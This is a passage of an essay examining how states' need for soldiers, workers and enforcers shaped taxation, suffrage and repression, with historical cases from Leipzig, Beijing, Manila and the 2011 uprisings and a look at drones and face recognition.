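Scheve and Stasavage think that war led to higher taxes on the rich by supplying a better argument about fairness. If the state conscripted poor men to fight, it could reasonably tax rich men more. Among the arguments made in British parliamentary speeches on tax fairness, the share claiming that higher taxes would make up for some other inequality rose from under 6% before the war to 62% during it. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than persuasion. The rich had capital, the poor and the middle class had most of the young men, and for a few decades armies badly needed young men. On this view, the rich accepted higher taxes in return for soldiers, and speeches about fairness mostly served to justify the exchange.

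Hemel's version fits step 3 of the argument much better, but the two are hard to separate, and neither explains the timing well. Britain's top tax rate peaked in 1920 and 1921, after the war had ended. The American top rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean armistice, then fell to 70% as the US was sending large numbers of troops to Vietnam. If these high rates were a concession in return for military service, they suggest that a concession can outlast the need that produced it by a generation, which is mildly reassuring about automation.

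Both versions predict that an army of machines would leave the poor with less bargaining power. *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, a Stanford FSI interview, gives the book's view that future wars are more likely to be fought with drones and professional soldiers than with mass armies, so high top tax rates are unlikely to return.

Mass war did not always increase the tax burden on the rich. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that it did so only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Governments could also make people more willing to fight without giving them much. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue, in a paper covered in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), that elites with conscript armies provided public goods and took less for themselves,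 but also promoted a common national identity.

### Two explanations of the vote

Many extensions of the vote came during or just after major wars. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, offer a formal explanation. A conscript who does not care about the outcome will fight badly, so an oligarchy with a mass army has to give him a reason to fight well. It can promise to share the country's wealth after victory, but once the war is over it has an incentive to break the promise. If the soldiers expect this, the oligarchy can make the promise credible by giving them the vote, because an elected government will redistribute wealth anyway.

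The bargain depends on the oligarchy having no other way to make each man fight hard. A ruler who could see which conscripts were shirking might reward and punish them individually, and he would give up less by doing so than by enfranchising all of them. Machine perception could therefore weaken this reason for democracy even in an entirely human army.

*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) gives a different reason why war might lead elites to extend the vote. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax that buys weapons, so they will vote for more weapons than the elite would. By giving them the vote, the elite commits the country to arming heavily, which gives it an advantage over its rivals. This explanation does not depend on soldiers' leverage. The paper supports it with case studies of Britain, France and the United States.

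*Forged Through Fire* (2017), by John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth, covers the longest period of these studies, from ancient Athens to the twentieth century. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that rulers who needed the poor to fight had to give them a political voice, and that rulers who also needed the money of the rich had to protect property. In their account, modern democracy, with votes for everyone and limits on what the majority can seize, came out of wars that needed both. Athens depended on poorer citizens to row its fleet, while many European kings bargained with nobles, hired soldiers and left the peasants with very little say. The book compares many cases but cannot show how large the effect was, and with a few dozen societies over 2,500 years, it is easy to find a war close in time to any reform.

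In *Martial origins of democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues found a statistical link between conscription and extensions of the suffrage, but not between conscription and other aspects of democratisation. Nor did they find that conscript armies protect elected governments from coups. If conscripts won anything, they won the vote but not the courts, free press and honest elections that make it meaningful. Causation may also run the other way. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3% more of their population than other great powers did, which could mean that people with rights are more willing to serve.

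In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Their explanation does not depend on the need for soldiers. The poor can threaten the elite only occasionally, for instance during a slump, and a promise to share wealth lasts only as long as the threat does. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it is hard to reverse. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite also gives up power because nobody believes its promises, but there it fears defeat in war rather than revolution.

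Oddly, the model implies that the elite must offer the vote when threats of revolution are rare rather than frequent. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose revolution is possible in a share *q* of all years, and the elite pays the poor an amount T only in those years. If the poor value each year at 90% of the year before, the payments are worth (1 + 9*q*)T to them when a threat arises. Suppose also that a revolution is worth 4T. If revolution is possible every second year, the payments are worth 5.5T and the poor accept them. If it is possible one year in ten, the payments are worth only 1.9T, so the elite must offer the vote, which is worth 10T if an elected government pays T every year.

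So surveillance that made dangerous moments rarer, but no less dangerous, would push this elite towards democracy. Surveillance that also made revolution likely to fail would have the opposite effect. If it cut the value of revolting from 4T to 1.5T, occasional payments would be enough to prevent a revolt, and if revolting became hopeless, the elite would not need to pay anything. Preventive repression of the kind that Dragu and Lupu model probably does both, and the second effect seems to matter more as the technology improves.

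Good evidence supports the revolutionary account in at least one case. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that the Swing riots, a wave of rural unrest in England in 1830 and 1831, helped to bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832 by increasing support for reformers in places near the riots. The world wars are harder to assign to one theory. The German revolution of 1918, for example, began with sailors who refused to go on fighting, so it supports both.

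Which machines threaten the vote depends on how people won it. If they won it through military service, drones that replace soldiers threaten it. If they won it because elites feared revolution, cameras and police software are the bigger threat, even in a country whose army is still full of conscripts. Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that the elite cannot easily take the vote back was safest when doing so required thousands of willing policemen.

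### Armies without rights, and rights without armies

The most obvious problem for step 3 is that dictatorships have raised enormous armies. *Marxists* (1985), from the American magazine Reason, compares countries by military personnel per thousand people. It gives 38.0 for North Korea against 14.7 for South Korea, 14.0 for East Germany against 7.8 for West Germany, and 16.3 for the Soviet Union against 9.1 for the United States. Europe's eight Marxist states averaged 13.8, and its other 17 countries 7.6. The magazine is libertarian and was making a case against Marxism, and South Korea was not a democracy either in 1985. Even so, North Korea's huge army did not bring its people political rights, which suggests that a need for soldiers does not reliably produce them.

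North Korea's rulers need a great many people and control them through compulsion, indoctrination and close surveillance. Rulers who depend on their people may bargain with them, but a ruler who already has an effective police state can often avoid this. Step 3 is therefore a tendency at best. A mass army does not guarantee freedom, so keeping human soldiers rather than replacing them with machines would not be enough to protect it.

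People have also won rights when nobody needed them to fight. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, and women did not serve in its army. Britain passed its Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884 when it was not fighting a mass war. Spain became a democracy in the 1970s after the death of its dictator. These cases show that rulers also gave way for other reasons, including strikes, riots, party competition and a changed idea of who counts as a citizen. They offer limited reassurance, because a government facing strikes or riots still depends on its people, and all three countries needed theirs to run the economy and police the streets.

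Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and Konstantinidis adds France, Italy and Spain after the end of the Cold War. All five democracies kept universal suffrage. This is the best evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which people lose their rights soon after the state stops needing them as soldiers. American citizens had pressed for the change themselves. The National Interest's *Roman Lessons for the American All-Volunteer Force* describes the volunteer army as emerging amid draft resistance during the Vietnam War, and compares that resistance with growing resistance to service in the Roman Republic's remote campaigns.

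Rome is a worrying comparison, since its professional soldiers came to depend on their generals and the Republic ended in civil war several generations later. Fifty or sixty years of voting without conscription is short by comparison. The five democracies, however, gave up only their dependence on conscripts. They still need taxpayers and workers, and their volunteers are still citizens who might refuse to fire on other citizens. Automating both the army and the economy would remove much more of a government's dependence on its citizens.

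### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Oil states come closer to testing that, because oil brings in a lot of money with very little labour. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. To explain this, he pointed to the low taxes and patronage of rentier states, their higher spending on internal security, and the possibility that they miss the changes in education and work that usually come with growth. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50% more likely than other countries to have an autocratic government.

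But dictators might come to rely on oil because they ruin the rest of the economy, and many oil states share a region, a history and foreign protectors, which could also explain their politics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over time, with data reaching back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in some tests they became less so. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil did harm democracy, but only from about the late 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, and oil began to support autocrats once their governments took over the industry.

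Kevin Tsui (2011) partly avoided this problem by studying oil discoveries, whose timing depends partly on luck. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years. On balance, the evidence favours a real effect since the 1970s, though its size is uncertain. Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. Oil seems to do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring democracies down, which fits the distinction between entrenching power and grabbing it.

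Rulers who get their money from oil still have to worry about their people. In 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced some $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and pay. The government did not need its citizens' taxes, so the spending was presumably meant to prevent unrest. A ruler in this position does not depend on the population for money, but he shares some of the wealth because he still relies on human guards and fears crowds. Effective surveillance and automated force would remove much of his reason to do so.

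Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil wealth in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect, as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that AI systems will replace workers as a source of income, which would leave governments and companies with little incentive to invest in people. Rulers benefited from schools, roads and hospitals because healthy, educated workers produced more, and Drago and Laine think this motive would weaken, as it has in many oil states. They recommend spreading AI widely, in forms that keep people economically useful, and strengthening democratic institutions before AI replaces workers.

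The comparison with oil is persuasive about incentives but weaker about who gets the money. A government can seize oil wells, whereas income from AI goes first to the companies that run it, which may be in another country. Andersen and Ross's result suggests that the political effect depends on whether the state captures the revenue. A government without powerful AI companies of its own might have idle citizens and no windfall, leaving it both poor and unaccountable. The oil evidence also comes from countries that trade with a world economy full of human workers, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if AI replaced those workers everywhere at once.

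### Drones and the rifleman

Several essays published in 2026 apply the military side of this history to drones. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026) starts from the familiar story that armoured horsemen favoured aristocracy, then guns made mass manpower decisive again and so favoured democracy. Cheap smart weapons may now reverse this. States could produce weapons without popular support, robots might obey orders that soldiers would balk at, and finding and killing dissenters might become relatively cheap.

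One reader objected that pikemen, longbowmen and guns had convincingly beaten cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy did not follow. The army figures support this objection. Muskets spread through Europe without raising the share of people who served, which stayed below 2% on average until the twentieth century. The railway ended the old pattern, and votes for all men became common only in the decades after railways arrived. If any military technology brought in mass democracy, it was more likely the railway than the rifle. This matters for the forecast because new weapons may not change much else if they do not change how many people the state needs.

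Another reader argued that robots cannot make a conquered or rebellious population accept a government, and that without acceptance a ruler gets little out of a modern economy. The reply was that a ruler who only wants mines and automated factories does not need acceptance. By the end they nearly agreed that robots could hold such places against a hostile population only if the ruler was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. Few governments have wanted to go that far, but relying on their reluctance is uncomfortable.

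In *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Major Bradley Craycraft, a US Army strategist, writes that the mass army "essentially created modern citizenship", and that autonomous forces will finish the separation of voters from war that the volunteer army started. He begins with Agincourt in 1415, where English commoners with longbows destroyed the French cavalry, but the vote did not reach all men in England until 1918. His fear that leaders will go to war more readily when no citizens die is plausible, but it assumes that conscription restrains leaders, which the record does not support very well. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, calls the evidence for this "at best inconclusive" and suggests looking at the size of the military relative to society, which is Andreski's ratio.

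Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes an attack near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024 in which drones and armed ground robots took Russian positions with no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield. Soldiers steered the machines remotely. Ukraine turned to robots because it was desperately short of men, and Severini thinks that Russia, with more men and less access to advanced electronics, may choose to use fewer robots. So far in the war, machines have helped an army short of soldiers do more with those it has, and both countries still draft people.

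Severini's main point is that coercive power is moving from citizens to the firms that make the machines. During the war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription tier for controlling unmanned munitions, and the cost of each drone doubled. Conscripts could never have doubled their pay in the middle of a war. Severini expects states to accept a new social contract with such firms, because seizing them would drive away the staff who make them valuable. If he is right, governments will keep making concessions to whoever supplies their force, but that will be far fewer people. Dorr and Shin's finding gives some idea of what those people could obtain, since elites with enough money could keep their taxes down even when states needed millions of soldiers.

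## When soldiers and police refused orders, and when they did not

Conscripts had little say over their pay, but any of them could refuse to shoot, and several governments fell after enough of them did. If it was mostly riflemen who refused, replacing them with machines would remove this check on governments, but if it was mostly their commanders, much of the check would survive for as long as people command the machines.

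### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

In the autumn of 1989 thousands of people in Leipzig, in communist East Germany, marched every Monday after prayers in the city's churches. On 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, telegraphed his regional party secretaries to prevent any further "riots" from the outset. For the next day's march the Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 police, state security troops, soldiers and factory militiamen, according to Hertle, in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. They planned to keep a march from forming or, if one formed, to split it up, encircle the parts and arrest the ringleaders. *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (Schneider, 1990) describes armoured trucks whose drivers had submachine guns and sixty rounds each, and thousands of extra units of blood ready for the wounded. Schneider could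 not establish whether anyone had given a special order to shoot.

More than 70,000 people came, when the police had expected 50,000 at most. At 6.35 p.m. Straßenburg got the interior minister's consent to switch to "self-protection", meaning his men would defend themselves but leave the march alone. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party secretary, then ordered them to take no action unless the crowd attacked. He had asked Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, whether to break up the march at the main station, but by the time Krenz rang back the marchers had passed it. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives Hackenberg more of the credit, saying that he revoked the order on his own authority when he could not reach Honecker by telephone. Krenz's supporters later said that he had prevented an attack, but the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Communist officials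 confirmed a different account, in which Krenz's instructions came only after the march had begun.

Apparently nobody gave an order to fire that evening, so there was none to disobey. But many militiamen had already refused to take part by staying at home or changing sides. Only one militia battalion turned up at full strength, and five other militia units had between 40% and 58% of their men.

Hertle thinks the authorities lost the will to act because the crowd was so large. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched it on a live television link, and the chief of staff saw no way to push so many people off the ring road. The camera probably made violence less likely here, because it showed officials how badly the crowd outnumbered their men. Machines could have made up for the missing militiamen, but Straßenburg and Hackenberg would still have had to decide whether to use the machines.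 Honecker lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

### Beijing, May and June 1989

On 18 May 1989, the day after Deng Xiaoping decided to impose martial law on Beijing, Major General Xu Qinxian left the hospital where he was recovering from kidney stones to receive orders. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based near the capital. His superiors told him to send in 15,000 men with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles by 20 May. In the record of his trial, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu recalls objecting that good and bad people were mixed in the crowds, and admits warning that the task might make one "a sinner of history". He told his superiors, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me." He thought the army should obey but was unwilling to take part himself.

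Even so, Xu telephoned the order to his army's political commissar. Drawing on a leaked video of the trial, Torigian (2026) writes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that fellow officers persuaded Xu the next day to drop his refusal and that he began giving instructions for the operation. He did not know that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to remove him, and the 38th Army set off without him.

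The first attempt failed anyway. Residents surrounded the columns, brought the soldiers food and argued with them, and after about three days worried commanders pulled them back. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes some ten days of indoctrination in camps outside the city, followed on 3 June by orders to take Tiananmen Square "at any cost". A man who rode with the 38th Army told Jacobs and Buckley that its soldiers first shot into the air and then into the crowds. Estimates of the civilian dead range from hundreds to more than 1,000.

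Xu's refusal may have made his old army more ruthless. His former driver says in Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion* that other officers worried about the consequences for themselves, and that the new leaders showed their determination by carrying out the crackdown with particular resolve. This is one man's recollection, but such an incentive is plausible wherever suspicion falls on a whole unit.

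Several other officers held back without saying so. Xu Feng, a division commander, kept his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio had broken down. Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests, found that the commander and political commissar of the 28th Group Army also resisted passively, and both lost their combat posts. In the second half of an interview with China Change (2016), he says the 1st Tank Division split on the road to the square. Its commander stopped when citizens blocked the way, and arrived a day late. Its chief of staff pressed on with the leading regiments, and some of their tanks crushed students at the Liubukou intersection.

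Deng could still succeed if a few units stopped or got lost. In the first half of Cao's (2016) interview, *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre*, Wu puts the force at about 200,000 troops from 14 of China's 24 group armies. The leaders mobilised so many partly because Xu had alarmed them. They also disconnected many of the telephones that senior officials used to speak to one another, which made it harder for doubters to find out how many others shared their doubts. In terms of the earlier example with 100 squads, Deng needed only a small fraction to obey. Human refusal is a weak check on a ruler who can call on that many separate units and needs only some of them.

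### Manila, February 1986

In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election in February 1986. Officers around the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, were already planning to storm the palace. *Rebel soldier on the other side of EDSA* (Jamandre, 2011) recounts how a marine captain, Ariel Querubin, exposed the plan by arresting some of the mutineers. Enrile and Fidel Ramos, the acting chief of staff, then took refuge in two military camps in Manila, and hundreds of thousands of civilians filled the avenue outside to protect them.

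At dawn on 24 February, the day before Marcos fled, helicopters of the 15th Strike Wing flew to Camp Crame with orders to attack. Instead they landed, and the crews jumped out waving white flags, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rebels, Bracing for Attack, Get an Air Force as Copter Crews Defect*. That morning a marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had guns trained on the same camp. When his superiors ordered him to fire, he replied that he was still positioning his cannons. He was recalled at about 11 a.m. and stripped of his command, according to Martial Law Chronicles Project's *Forgotten heroes of 1986 Edsa revolt*, which relies on his own report.

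Inquirer News' *Edsa ’86* attributes the refusals to the men's respect for Ramos, whom it calls their true leader, and their contempt for Marcos's corrupt chief of staff, Fabian Ver. Fear may also have played a part. According to Inquirer News' *Timeline*, an intelligence officer who had secretly joined the rebels exaggerated their strength to Balbas.

Armed drones would probably have changed events in Manila more than in any other case here. For some hours the rebels' survival depended on a few helicopter crews and one artillery commander. If the palace had controlled those weapons directly, it could have destroyed the camp before the crowd or the rest of the army could do much to stop it.

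A year later the new president, Corazon Aquino, thanked the soldiers with the words "for once in your lives you disobeyed" (Los Angeles Times, *Filipinos Mark Anniversary of 'People Power'*). By December 1989 she faced the sixth attempt by soldiers to overthrow her, which the Los Angeles Times (1989) called the most serious yet. Soldiers who can refuse a dictator can also turn on an elected president, so a country that keeps this check must accept some risk of coups.

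### Egypt, Bahrain and Syria in 2011

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, very different armies faced similar demands within a few weeks. In Egypt the police kept shooting until crowds overwhelmed them on 28 January, and President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and on 11 February its generals took over from Mubarak. An Egyptian commission later counted at least 846 dead.

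The Egyptian generals had businesses and careers that could survive Mubarak's departure, which fits Paine's argument about why competent armies stand aside. Their restraint did not come from a settled principle. In August 2013, after the army had removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, security forces broke up a sit-in by his supporters in Cairo's Rabaa Square. Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead in one day.

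Bahrain's monarchy is Sunni, while most Bahraini citizens are Shia. The monarchy kept Shia citizens largely out of the army and police and recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen instead. On 14 March 2011, about 1,000 Saudi troops and 500 Emirati police entered Bahrain, and two days later Bahraini forces cleared the protesters' camp at the Pearl Roundabout. No major unit defected. Few of the Bahraini soldiers and police had friends or relatives among the protesters, and many had come to the country because the government hired them.

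Syria's army split. President Bashar al-Assad belonged to the Alawite minority, roughly one Syrian in eight, and Alawites dominated the officer corps and the elite units. Those units fired on protesters from the spring of 2011. Tens of thousands of other soldiers, mostly Sunni conscripts, deserted, and some formed a rebel army. Their defection turned the uprising into a civil war, which Assad survived for thirteen years with help from Iran, Hezbollah and Russia.

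### What 323 campaigns show

Cases like these are easy to pick to suit an argument, so a larger sample is useful. Political scientist Erica Chenoweth at first suspected that only violence had achieved major political change. She and Maria Stephan then spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). The campaigns took place between 1900 and 2006 and sought to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works* reports that the nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

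Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, argue that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to neutralise the security forces and win over a government's supporters, while armed ones give it an excuse to retaliate. They code defection by security forces as either present or absent, and count it as present only if there was a large-scale, systematic failure to carry out orders. Individual deserters do not qualify, nor would a single general like Xu.

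*Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, reports that nonviolent campaigns with large-scale defections by soldiers or police were 46 times "more likely" to succeed than those without. The figure makes sense as a ratio of odds, but it cannot be a ratio of probabilities, since even a 3% chance multiplied by 46 is more than 100%. If one in three campaigns succeeded without defections, the odds would be 1 to 2. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 to 1, or a success rate of about 96%, for campaigns with defections. The precise figure deserves little weight, because it rests on a modest number of cases and Chenoweth and Stephan's page for the book carries a 2026 erratum that replaced an earlier one. But governments have rarely survived large-scale defections.

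Nonviolent campaigns for revolution have become less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that more than 40% succeeded from the 1960s until about 2010, and 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 fewer than 34% have succeeded, compared with 8% of violent campaigns. Chenoweth accepts that governments have become better at repression, but puts more weight on changes in the campaigns. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers have also come to rely on street demonstrations more than strikes, and on social media that the police can read. More movements now have violent fringes, which give soldiers a reason to shoot.

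Digital surveillance could have contributed to several of these changes, for instance by frightening people away from marches. But the decline began before most governments had much face recognition, and smaller crowds have many other possible causes, so the evidence doesn't support attributing the whole decline to machine perception.

### Did defection bring governments down?

Soldiers try to guess who will win, because they don't want to have fired on people who will form the next government. A regime that seems about to fall will therefore lose its troops, whatever caused its weakness. East Germany was in trouble well before 9 October. Tens of thousands of its citizens had left through Hungary that summer, and Mikhail Gorbachev showed no sign of sending Soviet tanks to rescue Honecker, though an earlier Soviet leadership had sent them to rescue his predecessor in 1953. The missing militiamen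 may have been responding to all of this.

Levine, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, describes the general disagreement over why campaigns succeed. On a structural theory, they succeed because of fractures already present in the regime, whereas Chenoweth and Stephan argue that what the protesters do is a better predictor. Their data cannot easily separate the two explanations, because researchers judge whether a breakdown in obedience was "systematic" after they know the outcome, and because soldiers are most likely to desert in the regimes that were weakest to begin with.

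Counting refusals can also err in the other direction, by understating how much the fear of defection restrains governments. A ruler who expects his troops to refuse may never give the order, as perhaps happened in Leipzig. That fear can restrain a government for decades without a single recorded refusal.

In Syria, desertions in 2011 and 2012 were not enough to bring down Assad's regime, which still had loyal elite units and rich foreign allies. Rebels attacked again in late November 2024, when Hezbollah was badly weakened and Russia was busy in Ukraine. Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, but his army still dissolved, and the rebels took Damascus on 8 December. This second wave of defections was at least partly a consequence of the regime's other weaknesses.

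Manila is good evidence that defection is sometimes a cause of a ruler's fall as well as a symptom, since Marcos still had the means to destroy the rebels on the morning his pilots landed among them and changed sides. If defection were only a symptom, machines that cannot desert would do little for a failing ruler, who would still run out of money and allies. Automated forces would probably matter most in crises like Manila's, where the outcome is in doubt and is decided within a few hours.

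### What soldiers say they would do

Researchers can ask soldiers about refusal before a crisis. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, shortly after President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration arrests. *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025) reports that only 9% said they would "obey any order", while another 9% did not know and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) describes the remaining 80% as understanding their duty to uphold the law even against orders.

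Far fewer, between a third and a half, said they would refuse specific orders to kill civilians by shooting or starvation, to torture prisoners, or to use a nuclear bomb against a city. When researchers asked about the nuclear bomb straight away, 69% of troops said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first had to think about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Telling respondents that shooting civilians breaks international law raised willingness to refuse by 8 percentage points. Soldiers' answers therefore seem to depend a good deal on what they have been thinking about, so legal training may make them somewhat more likely to refuse, and ten days of indoctrination by a ruler may make them less likely to.

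An older survey asked about something closer to a domestic crackdown. For his thesis, *Peacekeeping and U.N. Operational Control* (1995), the US Navy officer Ernest Guy Cunningham asked 300 marines in California in 1994 whether they would fire on Americans who resisted the confiscation of banned firearms. About 62% said they would not, and 26% said they would. As Beijing showed, a quarter of a force may be enough if the ruler can identify the soldiers who are willing to fire.

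None of these figures measures what soldiers would do if given such an order. Charli Carpenter, who directs the Massachusetts lab, calls that "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. The best-known evidence on the gap between what people predict they will do and what they do comes from civilians. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the psychologist Stanley Milgram reports describing to 110 people an experiment in which a scientist tells a volunteer to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. All 110 predicted that they would stop before the end. When he ran the experiment with 40 volunteers, 26 went on to the highest voltage. Some may have guessed that the shocks were fake, but the scientist had no power to punish anyone who refused, whereas an officer can arrest a soldier who does.

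Many of the troops in the 2025 survey imagined refusing quietly, by asking questions, creating diversions, going absent or "becoming violently ill". Balbas and Xu Feng behaved in much the same way. Close monitoring would make this harder. A commander who could see Xu Feng's position on a screen would not have had to ask over the radio where his division was. Quiet refusal also does less to encourage others. The Conversation cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that soldiers take courage when comrades disobey, and that open refusal is the most effective.

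### How rulers secured obedience before AI

Rulers knew about this weakness long before drones existed, and they found several ways around it. The oldest is to hire people with no ties to the crowd. Bahrain's foreign policemen are a modern example, and the kings of France kept Swiss regiments for similar reasons. When a crowd stormed the Tuileries palace in Paris in August 1792, many of the French national guards joined it, while the Swiss fought on and lost about 600 men. The king still lost his throne. Rulers can also borrow another state's army, which brings in more force but lets a foreign government decide whether to use it. Soviet tanks kept East Germany's rulers in power in 1953, but Soviet troops stayed in their barracks in 1989.

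Other rulers recruit from a favoured group at home. Assad's Alawite officers had good reason to fear what would follow his fall, and most stayed loyal for years. But there were too few Alawites to replace the Sunni infantry, much of which he could not trust, and in July 2015 he publicly admitted that the army was short of men. Two months later Russia began bombing his enemies. Machines would ease this shortage of manpower more than any other problem.

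A third approach is to set armed services against one another, as Saudi Arabia does with its army and its National Guard. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that coups were more likely to fail where rival forces existed. But creating a new force made a coup attempt more likely in the following year, because officers resent the competition. Services that do not share information or train together also fight badly in wars.

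High pay keeps soldiers loyal only until someone offers more. Rome's emperors paid their praetorian guards far better than ordinary legionaries, but in AD 193 the guards murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne. Didius Julianus won by offering 25,000 sesterces per guard and ruled for about nine weeks. Career rewards can also fail to secure loyalty. Marcos rewarded loyal generals by keeping them on past retirement age, which blocked the careers of younger officers, and some of those officers joined the plot against him.

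In 1989 Deng dealt with the risk that soldiers would refuse orders mostly by using more troops than he needed and rewarding those who obeyed. *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’* (Wu, 2017) describes a book that covers, among other things, the army's precautions against mutiny and the promotions it gave afterwards. Most governments could not move 200,000 troops to one city, and doing so left Beijing's rulers exposed to the force they had assembled.

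All these methods require money or reduce fighting ability or independence, so even an imperfect machine might look attractive by comparison. Feldstein says in an interview with Gould that AI tools for repression can be expensive to develop but are cheaper and less politically risky than relying wholly on security forces. He adds that coups were the most common way for autocrats to lose power until the late 1980s, and that the main threat has since come from popular revolt and elections. Ethnic recruitment, rival services and lavish pay were mostly meant to prevent coups, and they can leave a ruler with too few reliable men to face a crowd of 70,000.

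Automation therefore adds less in a country like Bahrain, where the ruler already has enforcers who will fire on citizens, than in one whose soldiers and police come from the whole population, as they do in most democracies. Democratic leaders cannot easily hire a foreign police force or fill the army with one ethnic group unnoticed, but they can buy drones for ordinary military reasons.

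## Measurements of how far machines replace watchers and enforcers

Estimating how many people such machines could replace is partly a matter of counting. East Germany's secret police are a good place to start because hardly any government has employed so many people to watch a population of that size.

### The Stasi as a baseline

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,105 full-time employees at its height, according to EBSCO. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's estimate of 189,000 informers in 1989, when the country had about 16.4 million people. Together, the employees and informers amounted to one watcher for every 59 inhabitants, or about 17,000 per million. During Stalin's terror in the 1930s, the Soviet Union had one secret police officer for every 5,830 people, so a government can frighten a population with far fewer people than it needs to watch one closely.

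Even the Stasi could listen to very little of what people said. As a rule of thumb, transcribing an hour of recorded speech takes about four hours, and longer on a bad line. If all 91,105 employees had done nothing but transcribe for eight hours a day, they could have covered about 40 seconds of speech per inhabitant per day.

Informers heard what people said in kitchens and canteens, and they could also befriend a suspect or set members of a group against one another. A microphone or camera can replace an informer only where there is something for it to record.

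### From a face to a match

Face recognition software first finds the faces in an image. A neural network then turns each face into a *template*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people, until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The software next compares the new template with every template on a watchlist and scores each pair for similarity. Finally, it raises an alert if a score exceeds a threshold the operator chose.

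The best-known tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a woman called Marcia who walks through a video clip. The software loses track of her twice, so it searches the watchlist three times, and she scores 1.626, 2.798 and 4.498. With a threshold of 4.0, the software identifies her in the third search. Lowering the threshold to 3.0 would still identify her, but it would also produce a false alert for Mary, who scores 3.142 in the first search.

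Two error rates describe a facial recognition system. The *miss rate* is the share of people on the watchlist whom the software fails to recognise, and the *false alert rate* is the share of people not on the list who set off an alert. Raising the threshold, the match score needed to trigger an alert, increases misses and reduces false alerts, so a single figure such as "99% accurate" is of little use. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would have raised identifications by 1.7% and false alerts by 0.23%, and that the police's chief scientific adviser did not think the gain was necessarily worth it.

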